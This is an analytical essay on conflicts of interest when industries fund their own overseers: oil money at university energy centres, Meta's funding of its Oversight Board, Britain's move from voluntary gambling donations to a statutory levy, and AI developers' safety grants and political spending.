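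The heavily funded centres wrote much more positively about gas than about wind or hydropower. Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes it. Centres that depended less on the industry wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. Heavily funded centres were also more positive in sentences that named their donors, though a sentence thanking a sponsor would also score as positive. Only 23% of the reports from Columbia, MIT and Stanford explicitly acknowledged their funding.

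Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and the economist Geoffrey Heal, also at Columbia, disputed all this. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, made several objections:

- VADER scores a sentence's general mood and not its attitude to gas. It gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a strongly positive 0.735.
- About a third of the 1,556 Columbia sentences about gas weren't sentences at all. They included tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive.
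- When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the same 1,556 items, it rated 24% as positive towards gas, where VADER had rated 68%. It judged most of the others neutral.
- The comparison centres concentrate on climate and sustainability, while Columbia's also studies markets and geopolitics, so the two would write about gas differently whoever paid.

Bordoff and Heal add in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025) that the less dependent centres were more favourable to oil than the heavily funded ones, and more favourable to gas than to wind. Neither result fits the theory well.

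The criticism of VADER is convincing, but in this response Bordoff and Heal reanalysed only Columbia's sentences. A crude program would presumably make errors in scoring sentences about gas at every centre. Those errors could explain the gap only if they favoured gas more at the heavily funded centres, perhaps because their reports contain more tables. Running all the sentences through a better model would settle this, and would now be easy.

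The difference in subject matter is harder to deal with, because it might be either an innocent explanation or the effect that critics fear. If a centre chose to study gas markets before oil companies decided to support it, the money didn't change what it wrote, though it may have helped the centre publish more than others. A better test would compare each centre's reports before and after a large gift, but many centres didn't disclose their donors or the dates of gifts. Some of the "less dependent" centres may therefore have had oil money too, which would make the measured gap too small.

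I think the study is decent evidence that oil-funded centres write about gas differently, but weak evidence that the money is the reason. Almond and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the funding caused the difference.

Hiltner and colleagues found little other research that measures bias. They screened around 14,000 articles on research funding and conflicts of interest, and only seven discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. Of the 35 publications they reviewed, 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and academics critical of universities' ties to the industry. Stronger evidence that industry money biases research comes from other fields, such as medicine, where company-sponsored studies are more favourable to the sponsor's product than other studies are.

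The review has better evidence of motive. A 1978 manual for industries facing regulation recommended discreetly hiring leading experts or giving them grants, because "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". In 2017 a public relations firm suggested Princeton to BP as a partner that could help in "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". The firm's pitch directly describes a purchase of legitimacy, though it doesn't prove what BP wanted.

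### The case for taking the money

Oil companies know how to drill, build at sea and handle gases under pressure, and much climate work needs those skills, such as storing captured carbon dioxide underground. OGCI's members are developing more than 50 carbon capture projects, which could in theory handle up to 500 million tonnes a year by 2030, but projects in development haven't captured any carbon dioxide yet.

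Some of the research has been good, too. BP has long sponsored Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative. In 2004 the initiative's directors published an influential list of existing technologies that could hold emissions steady. The list included wind, solar and nuclear power alongside options that suit an oil company, such as carbon capture and replacing coal with gas.

Refusing oil and gas money would be expensive for universities. MIT's Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies. Inside Climate News reports that American states have cut research funding for public universities, so some institutions, such as the University of California, San Diego, are pursuing disclosure rules instead of a ban. Public funding can also favor fossil fuels. Hiltner and colleagues cite a study of government-funded energy and environmental researchers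 at two Alberta universities, where 52% worked on fossil fuels and 15% on renewables, biofuels or efficiency. The study attributes this partly to the industry's influence on the government.

Bordoff, in *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies*, argues that good terms can manage the risk of taking fossil fuel money. His centre expected about 15% of its revenue in its 2024–25 budget to come from oil and gas producers. It normally accepts company money only as unrestricted gifts, keeps the gifts at similar sizes so that no donor dominates, and lists its donors online. He also asks how far a ban on such funding would extend, since more than 95% of the vehicles Ford makes need petrol or diesel.

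Bordoff concedes that companies may give to improve their reputations, and that researchers may slant findings to keep their funding. Unrestricted gifts stop a donor from ordering a particular result, but the donor can still decline to give the next year, as Peabody Coal did with the St. Louis NAACP. Unrestricted gifts also don't prevent selective funding.

Technology companies have similar ties to the people who study their products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. This finding doesn't show whether the ties changed what the professors published.

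## Meta's Oversight Board and other bodies paid for by the companies they judge

Unlike oil companies that fund research on their industry at university energy centres, Meta pays for a body that can overrule it. Its Oversight Board hears appeals from people who think Facebook, Instagram or Threads wrongly removed a post or left one up. Meta has always been open about the funding, so the Board isn't a front group, but the people who judge the company depend on its money.

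Noah Feldman, a law professor, suggested the Oversight Board to Facebook, as Meta was then called, in January 2018. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, quotes his memos, which recommended a body whose decisions would be "widely understood as legitimate". Feldman wrote that a public, court-like design would help the company "capture the legitimacy benefits of decisional independence". He also wanted the Board to resist pressure for censorship.

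Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, first suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" in an interview that April, little more than a week before Congress questioned him. Facebook was then in trouble over Russian influence operations and over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data. The memos and the timing are good evidence that Facebook wanted legitimacy, although Feldman wrote the memos as an outsider trying to persuade.

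### How the Board works

In October 2019 Facebook created a Delaware trust that owns and funds the company that runs the Board. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has paid in. The Oversight Board said in 2022 that the trustees could spend the money only on running the Board.

Meta had a large part in choosing the Board's members. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) set out a plan for the company to pick a few initial members, who would help choose others. The Board would then lead the selection. The trust formally appoints and removes members, and Meta stresses that it can't fire them. Meta employees and their spouses can't join.

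Meta also kept some control over the trust. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), Meta chose which trustee would be chair. Another Facebook document (2020) shows that the trustees needed Meta's consent to change the terms. The trustees restated the agreement in 2025, but Meta evidently still has a say, because in 2026 the Board needed its approval to work for other companies.

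The Board's power depends on the type of question:

- *Individual posts.* The Board's ruling binds Meta, which must also apply it to identical posts in a similar context. The charter names no way to enforce this.
- *Policy.* The Board can recommend new rules. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may refuse.
- *Other matters.* According to Douek, the rules in force in 2024 didn't let the Board review decisions about accounts, advertising or groups, or about which posts the software promotes.

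Cases reach the Oversight Board as appeals from users or referrals from Meta. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 cases submitted that year, eight of them by Meta. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 submissions. Meta's referrals include some of the most important cases, such as the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021. Meta can also withdraw a request, as it did in May 2022 with one for guidance on posts about the war in Ukraine. The Board called the withdrawal "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

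### What Meta has paid

| Announced | Amount | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The launch and first years |
| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million | Through 2027 |
| 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

In the Board's annual report, the chair of the trust described the 2024 commitment as a single contribution of $30 million, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives at least $30 million a year for three years, or at least $90 million in total. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, attributes the same figure to Reuters. Both accounts could be right if the $30 million was the first of several yearly payments. But the trust received the money, so its chair is the better source, and $30 million is the only amount the chair confirmed.

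The four amounts in the table total $323 million, less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024. By the gift inequality, the Board could easily pay for itself. European law allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover, which would be about $10 billion for Meta. If the Board lowered the chance of one fine of that size by just over three percentage points, the expected saving would cover everything Meta has spent.

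### What "implemented" means

The Board made 317 recommendations between January 2021 and August 2025. MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of them. The Board's annual report gives 74%, but that figure includes recommendations Meta is still working on and ones describing things Meta says it already does.

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
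| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports implementation, or says it already does this, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

Published information therefore confirms that Meta at least partly carried out 107 recommendations, about a third of the total. (The top four rows add up to 243, or 77%, and the whole table to 315, so the Board's own figures don't quite agree.) Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* gives a higher figure, 80% of 292 recommendations, but this includes those whose feasibility Meta was still assessing.

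Every recommendation counts equally in these totals, whether it clarifies the wording of a rule or changes what millions of people can post. Douek also criticised the Board for tracking whether Meta made a change without tracking whether the change helped anyone. The later annual report partly answers this with data from Meta:

- Users who break certain rules for the first time can now avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson. In three months nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished, so about 2.4 million avoided a penalty.
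- Meta stopped removing nearly every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") about people it lists as dangerous. The word had caused more removals than any other. Afterwards, the number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%.
- Meta began labelling AI-made images and videos. Facebook users saw 360 million labelled posts in 29 days and clicked on 6 million of the labels, or under 2%.

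The penalty figure is the most convincing, because those users would otherwise have received a penalty. The rise in posts about "shaheed" could partly reflect events in the Middle East, since the Board compared two different periods. The label figures measure only how many people saw or clicked on a label, not whether it stopped anyone from believing a fake.

### Fact-checking and hate speech in 2025

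In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with *Community Notes*, comments that users write and rate. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* describes the other changes, which included dropping some rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta would also leave up many posts that broke its rules unless somebody reported them.

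These were the largest changes to Meta's speech rules since it created the Board, and Meta did not consult the Board about them, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Zuckerberg reportedly led them himself after meeting President-elect Trump. The Board had no power to stop him, because it can only advise on policy.

The Board later criticised the changes, complaining in April 2025 that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. Some observers found its rulings much milder. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, ran an article headlined "The Oversight Board gives Meta a pass on anti-trans posts".

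In March 2026 the Board warned that Community Notes were "not a proper substitute" for fact-checking. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reports that American users published about 900 notes in the programme's first six months, while fact-checkers labelled roughly 35 million posts in the European Union. The comparison exaggerates the gap because one fact-check can put labels on many copies of the same claim, but even at 1,000 posts per fact-check, there would have been about 35,000 fact-checks.

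### Funding cuts in 2026

On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding them after 2028. It also reported that Meta had already cut the budget significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Platformer's sources said ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option", and the two sides were discussing a compromise. One possibility was a complete split, after which the Board's trust would set up a new body to serve other platforms.

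Meta replied that it had already committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". But Engadget learned that Meta had handed over only half of the 2028 money, a smaller sum than in earlier years. On 28 May, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced additional funding through 2028. He did not mention 2029 or give an amount, but Reuters put it at $13 million. If that sum is meant to cover all of 2028, it is about a quarter of the $50 million a year that Meta promised in 2022.

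Meta's reasons for the cuts are uncertain. It was cutting costs to pay for AI data centres, which could explain them without any dislike of the Board. Nick Clegg, the Board's strongest champion among Meta's executives, had left in 2025. In 2018 American politicians were attacking Facebook for having too much unaccountable power over speech, so a body that shared this power was useful. By 2025 the incoming president wanted less moderation, and a board of human rights experts did not help with that. If Meta was buying legitimacy, one would expect it to spend less on the Board once it needed less legitimacy.

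### Why irrevocable money still leaves the Board dependent

Suppose a company puts $60 million in a trust for a board that costs $30 million a year to run. For two years the board can rule however it likes, because the company can't take the money back. But everyone who works there knows, without any threat from the company, that it will decide whether they have jobs in the third year.

The company could remove this dependence with an endowment large enough to fund the board from investment income. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a board that costs $30 million a year would need $750 million. If endowed, Meta's $323 million would have produced about $13 million a year indefinitely, the same as the reported top-up for 2028. An endowment would also be a costlier signal of commitment, because the company could not withhold later payments.

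The Board could also become less dependent on Meta by finding other customers. It has been talking privately to AI companies, and its members have argued publicly that AI developers need similar oversight. But the Board's legal documents would have to change first, and when Engadget reported on the talks in April 2026, Meta hadn't indicated whether it would agree. Meta's reluctance is understandable, because Board members have seen confidential details of its moderation systems and it now competes with the companies that might hire the Board. Even so, the Board's only funder can stop it from finding another.

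The Board has kept trying to reach AI companies. In July it published a critique of leading AI models, and Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) described this as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. On 1 October the Board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Extra funders would make the Board less dependent on Meta but not fully independent, because a board that needs new customers may be tempted to go easy on them.

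There is no clear sign that fear for its budget has stopped the Board from criticising Meta. In September 2026, when Meta planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that it was still waiting for a report on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. The next month the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. It also objected to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

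Those statements were blunt, but Meta didn't have to act on them. A binding decision that cost Meta a lot would be a better test of independence, but the Board's remit allows few such decisions. Douek also found that the Board often avoided a definite answer in its hardest cases. She wrote in 2024, before the cuts, so worry about money probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Councils at Twitter and Google

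Two other technology companies set up outside councils with much less protection. Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and by 2022 about 100 member organisations advised it on problems such as harassment and child abuse. The members were volunteers with no power over decisions. In December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting.

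In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to a council that would advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. They thought a seat on the council would give her respectability she didn't deserve. Under this pressure from its own staff, Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

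Neither company had to break a contract or abandon any money. To close the Board, Meta would have to let the Board's funds run out over several years while reporters watched, and it did find more money within two months of Platformer's story. The trust has given the Board more time and made closing it more embarrassing. A legal structure offers less protection when the overseers also work for the company, as with the overlapping boards of OpenAI and its non-profit foundation.

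### Deflecting regulation or winning changes

Critics of the Board argue that it exists to make Meta look accountable without Meta giving up any power that matters. Douek compares it to courts under authoritarian governments. A ruler may allow judges real independence, because fair trials make the regime look respectable and attract investors, but keep them away from cases that affect who holds power. Meta likewise lets the Board rule freely on individual posts but keeps product design and advertising outside the Board's authority.

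The Board itself has gained legitimacy. Douek notes that early critics called it "toothless", yet legal databases now list its decisions next to court judgments, and most observers take its existence for granted. Meta has benefited somewhat too. Israel's Supreme Court has cited the Board as an example of the due process that Meta offers its users.

It's harder to show that the Board has prevented any law. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, two years after the Board started work. The act lets users take disputes with platforms to certified outside bodies. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The Oversight Board says its trust helped set up the centre with a one-time grant. The US Congress has passed no general law on how platforms moderate speech, but constitutional protection for free speech would make one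 difficult even without the Board. Malhotra's surveys make it plausible that a voluntary body weakens support for strict rules, but nobody seems to have run the same test on the Board.

The Board's defenders can point to changes that outsiders had failed to get. Douek writes that activists had sought some of them for years and that the Board made Meta reveal how parts of its moderation system work. Without the Board, Zuckerberg would have decided alone in most countries. Those are real gains, and 2.4 million avoided penalties in three months is a lot for a body of about 20 people.

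But most of the Board's known successes concern how Meta explains its rules, labels content or corrects its own mistakes, and they rarely threatened Meta's profits or its relations with a government. The January 2025 changes did affect its relations with a government, and Meta made them without asking the Board.

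## Gambling charities before and after a compulsory levy

Until April 2025, British gambling companies had power over the charities that treat gambling addiction because they could stop donating, much as Meta can let its Oversight Board close by not renewing its funding. The government then replaced the donations with a *statutory levy*, which firms must pay by law and whose use they do not control. The industry still pays for much the same services, so Britain is a good place to see what changes when giving stops being voluntary.

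### What operators chose to give

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies in Great Britain, required each one to give money every year to research, prevention or treatment. It had no legal power to set the amount, and some companies gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that passed it on to treatment providers, education projects and researchers. In *How we are funded*, GambleAware asked for at least 0.1% of *gross gambling yield*, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. A bookmaker with a yield of £100 million would be asked for at least £100,000.

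The first total below comes from SBC News' *GambleAware lauds big four donations but decries inconsistent approach* (2022), and the later ones come from GambleAware.

| Year to March | Donations to GambleAware | Share from the four largest operators | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £34.7 million | 89% | £3.8 million |
| 2023 | £46.5 million | 92% | £3.6 million |
| 2024 | £49.5 million | 94% | £2.9 million |

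The smaller companies gave GambleAware less each year while the largest gave more. Some may have supported other charities, but the pattern fits an industry in which each firm prefers that others pay.

### The pledges and the argument over a levy

The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy. They left it unused for almost 20 years, so companies had a standing reason to donate enough to avoid one. In June 2020, six months before the government asked for evidence on reforming the Act, the largest operators pledged to give £100 million by March 2024. According to SBC News (2024), they would raise their donations in steps from 0.25% of yield to 1%.

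The companies gave more than they had pledged. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's lobby group, puts their donations at £122.5 million and the whole industry's at £172.5 million, according to Focus Gaming News' *Major UK gambling operators surpass pledge on gambling harm donations*.

When the government settled the details of the levy in November 2024, the lobby group's chief executive, Grainne Hurst, reminded ministers that members had voluntarily given more than £170 million. SBC News' *DCMS settles RET Levy orders and activates stake limits* (2024) reports that she added that the money supported charities caring for 85% of the problem gamblers in treatment. By then the group accepted a levy and was arguing about its terms. The culture department, DCMS, had also heard a complaint that its plans would in effect penalise the four largest companies for choosing to give more.

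It's unclear whether the pledge delayed the levy. The government's review lasted until April 2023, under three prime ministers, which could explain a good deal of delay by itself. But delay could save a large company millions of pounds a year. A company with a yield of £1 billion that gave 0.25% paid £2.5 million a year, and it would have paid £11 million under the levy's top rate of 1.1%.

The pledge didn't preserve the voluntary system, partly because only the largest companies had made it. DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) says that many operators weren't paying their fair share, and that people thought the industry had an inappropriate influence over where the money went. In Malhotra's surveys, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules most when the whole industry joined.

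### GambleAware's critics and its reply

Experts quoted by the Hippocratic Post said the system did not distribute companies' money in a fully independent or efficient way. They also complained that nobody independently evaluated its long-term results and that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, did not regulate it.

In GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2024–25, the trustees replied that their governance ensured the industry had "no input or influence" on the charity's work. They said that nine in ten patients improved after completing treatment, and that the charity had been calling for a statutory levy since 2017.

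GambleAware's policy record supports the trustees better than Drinkaware's would have. While Drinkaware warned the public about minimum pricing, GambleAware asked for a levy on its own donors. In May 2024 it also recommended replacing the industry's slogan, "Take Time To Think", with health warnings. But it wasn't neutral on the levy, because it hoped to keep distributing the money (SBC News, 2026).

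The treatment figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It excludes people who dropped out, and people often seek help when things are at their worst, so some would have improved without treatment.

Neither of the regulators that looked at the system settled whether donors had influence. In 2023 the Gambling Commission advised the government to stop relying on voluntary contributions, but it was judging the funding model and made no finding against the charity. DCMS wrote of a "perception" of influence and gave no example of a donor interfering. Between May 2025 and March 2026, CQC inspectors assessed the 14 treatment services in GambleAware's network (CQC, 2026). This partly answered the complaint about inspection, just before the network lost its funder, but the inspectors examined the care, not the donors.

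### How the levy works

Every licensed operator must now pay by 1 October each year. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, sets these rates:

| Type of business | Levy as a share of the previous year's yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres, on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gaming machine technical licences | 0.1% |

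Charity lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes, and the National Lottery is exempt. DCMS set lower rates for some businesses because of their higher fixed costs and weaker links to harm.

The department expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. According to Murray (2025), then a minister, it raised just under £120 million in its first year. The four largest operators gave GambleAware £46.6 million in 2023–24. If that was 1% of their yield, the top levy rate would cost them about £51 million. This figure is rough because they may also pay for software licences. Most of the extra money probably comes from companies that had given little. That may explain why the lobby group stopped resisting, since the levy cost its biggest members only slightly more than the pledge and their competitors would have to pay too.

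The companies have no say in how public bodies spend the money:

| Purpose | Who decides | Share | First year, roughly | GambleAware's spending, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | NHS England | 50% | £60 million | £37.7 million |
| Prevention | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department | 30% | £36 million | £7.4 million |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder | 20% | £24 million | £3.8 million |

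The Scottish and Welsh governments control their shares of the treatment and prevention money, and the Gambling Commission gets a small part of the research money. Treatment has gained less than the table suggests, because NHS England is now also responsible for regional NHS clinics. In *Gambling*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Dalton (2025) described a separate budget for these clinics.

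### What happened to the charities

DCMS had told operators to keep giving at the same level until the levy began, but GambleAware's income fell from £86.5 million in 2023–24 to £29.7 million in 2024–25. SBC News' *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (2026) attributes the fall to lower donations and to a sharp drop in regulatory settlements, which are payments from companies that the regulator has caught breaking rules. The charity spent nearly £49 million that year, about £19 million more than it received. Only the donations were voluntary, and the large companies had little to gain from giving for another year, because their pledge had just ended and the levy was already certain or nearly so.

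GambleAware's trustees decided in July 2025 to close the charity, and it shut on 31 March 2026. A week later OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) listed provisional grants to 33 organisations, worth £25.4 million. Some of GambleAware's former grantees appear to have done well out of the change, but OHID's grants cover two years and GambleAware's figures cover one:

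| Organisation | GambleAware grant, 2024–25 | OHID grant, average per year |
|---|---|---|
| YGAM (education for young people) | £3.1 million | £1.5 million |
| Betknowmore (support services) | £1.6 million | £1.5 million |
| Addiction Recovery Agency | £423,000 | £513,000 |
| EPIC Restart Foundation (recovery support) | £454,000 | None |

YGAM's funding from this source has roughly halved, though the comparison isn't exact because GambleAware's grants also paid for some work that NHS England's budget now covers.

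The transition was worst for organisations that didn't fit the new rules. Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, lost its funding because it is a limited company, and it began charging users in England and Scotland. By November OHID had changed course, but people trying to stop gambling had spent months without the free version. *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Kathryn Evans, 2026) lists a provisional £2.71 million for Gamban.

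To cover funding gaps, DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* offered three months of support from 1 April 2026 to charities that had lost their voluntary funding and failed to get levy money. However, applications stayed open until 30 April, so a charity could have been a month into the gap before it applied.

Treatment also started the year with some uncertainty. NHS England had yet to announce its awards when it took over on 1 April, according to its *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*. The largest providers seem to have survived the change. Gordon Moody, which runs residential treatment, has since signed its agreement, and *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026) shows that GamCare, which runs the national helpline, had savings to draw on. In April, Wales opened a specialist service, a 24-hour helpline and a free online therapy course, Paul Evans (2026) reports in *Wales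 leads UK with Nationwide access to gambling support programme*.

The main services survived, but comparing waiting times and the number of people treated before and after April 2026 would better show how patients fared. GambleAware reported that its network saw half of its users within five days of referral, which provides a baseline for judging NHS England's performance.

### Whether the research is more independent

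A compulsory levy alone wouldn't make charities independent of the industry, because they could still accept donations from bookmakers. OHID therefore requires grantees to refuse direct industry funding from April 2026, except from lotteries. Grantees must also review any materials they adopted while taking money from the industry or from GambleAware. OHID thus treats GambleAware's money as a possible source of bias, despite its trustees' assurances. Councils that want levy money must also confirm that they take none from gambling companies.

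UKRI has begun to pay for work that a bookmaker would be unlikely to choose. London South Bank University's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026) describes an award to the university and the charity Gambling with Lives for a school programme that challenges the "gamble responsibly" message. The partnership was already in its sixth year, so the levy didn't create it. Other projects are at an earlier stage. Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *A Co-produced Research Partnership to Transform the UK Gambling Harm Support* (2026) describes a 12-month project to set priorities and write a proposal for a four-year programme on treatment.

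It's too early to say whether findings will differ under the levy. The rules have removed the most obvious way to fund research selectively. But researchers who want to know how betting apps affect heavy losers need records that the companies hold, and a levy doesn't by itself give them access.

The government also has an interest in what the research finds. Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports worries that research would become political. Ministers want the gambling sector to grow as well as to do less harm, so a study showing that advertising causes addiction might be as unwelcome to them as to a bookmaker.

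### What compulsion leaves in place

Under the compulsory levy, an operator can no longer earn much credit for giving, because committed and indifferent companies pay the same. Operators can also no longer punish a charity by ending their donations.

The industry can still point to the services it pays for, and £120 million a year is more impressive than £50 million. A voter who learns that bookmakers fund NHS treatment may feel that the industry is taking responsibility for the harm it causes, even though the law requires the payment. Nobody seems to have tested how much legitimacy a compulsory payment confers. It presumably confers less than a voluntary one, but it is permanent and has the government's endorsement.

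Public services also now depend on the industry's revenue. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and acknowledged that this would shrink the sector. If a ban cut every operator's yield by 20%, the levy would raise about £24 million less a year, and treatment would lose £12 million of that. A charity funded by the levy therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet about a policy that would help its patients.

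The problem is manageable. Operators pay on the previous year's yield, so commissioners would know about a fall in advance. Ministers could also restore the money by raising the top rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the other rates in proportion. If the ban worked, fewer people would need treatment.

Charities have also swapped one uncertain funder for another. The levy gives the system a steady income, but NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment VCSE Grant Fund* offers charities up to £20 million for 2026–27 only, after which local NHS boards are due to take over. iGaming Daily's *From Gordon Brown to GamCare* (2026) reports that GamCare's trustees have raised concerns about what will happen after that. Charities in this position may hesitate to criticise ministers, as charities before the levy may have hesitated to criticise bookmakers.

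The levy also gives a company very little reason to make its own products safer. Operators in the same category pay the same rate however much harm they do. The Lords committee found that the industry relies heavily on a small proportion of high-spending customers. If an online casino turned away addicted gamblers who lose £10 million a year to it, it would save £110,000 in levy payments but lose £10 million in revenue.

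## What AI developers give for safety and what they spend on politics

AI developers pay no levy, so each company decides how much to give for safety and who receives it, as British bookmakers did before 2025. The public learns most of the sums from the donors' announcements. The companies and some of their executives also spend money on American politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic and several wealthy individuals to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes company and personal money, from donors who want more regulation as well as donors who want less.

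OpenAI's contributions are especially hard to sort out because "OpenAI money" can mean money from the company, from the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls and partly owns the company), or from the personal funds of executives such as Greg Brockman, the company's president. The main safety programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic support also differ in who controls them.

| Programme | Who pays | What they promised | Who controls it |
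|---|---|---|---|
| AI resilience grants | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in first grants | OpenAI Foundation |
| AI Safety Fund, for outside research | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Over $10 million | The developers' industry body |
| The Alignment Project, for outside research | OpenAI, among others | $7.5 million from OpenAI | Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body |
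| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, for cybersecurity | OpenAI | $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support | OpenAI |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | British government, OpenAI and Anthropic | £100 million from the government, up to £200 million in kind from the companies | A planned independent non-profit |
| Project Glasswing, for software repair | Anthropic | Early access to a powerful model | Anthropic |

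### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that prepared its business to go public. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. That stake is worth about $130 billion and makes the Foundation the largest non-profit in the United States, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

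In spring 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Part of this would count towards an earlier promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. OpenAI declined to tell the Chronicle how quickly the foundation would invest the $25 billion, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

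By early October the Foundation had announced about $415 million:

- $100 million for medical research, starting with Alzheimer's disease
- more than $130 million for AI resilience, the programme that Zaremba runs, including a grant to the non-profit SecureBio for detecting outbreaks
- more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen describe in *Public Data for Health* (2026)
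- $50 million for 163 community groups, arts organisations and local newsrooms, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists
- $9.5 million left over from the previous year's community fund, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*

That is a reasonable pace for the first half of the year, but the announced grants may not have been paid yet. Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was still finalising the resilience grants, and grants of this size often run for several years. The Foundation's tax return for 2026, which will show what it paid, won't be public until 2027. In 2024, before the restructuring, OpenAI made only $7.5 million in grants.

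Less than a third of the $415 million is a safety contribution. The rest may do a lot of good, but it won't make AI less dangerous. For example, a grant that helps the Nashville Jazz Workshop make its concert archive searchable is ordinary philanthropy with some promotion of AI. The community grants also reach organisations in 35 states, and they resemble the education and social service grants that, in Bertrand and colleagues' data, tracked committee seats most closely. Nobody has shown that politics influenced the Foundation's choices, though an economist could test this in a few years with the same method.

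American private foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. It would struggle to pay out that share anyway, because most of its wealth is a stake in a single company, not cash.

The larger complaint is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics. On paper the Foundation controls the company, whereas an ordinary corporate foundation answers to its company. An agreement with California's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to add a director who wasn't on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which brought the number of separate directors to two.

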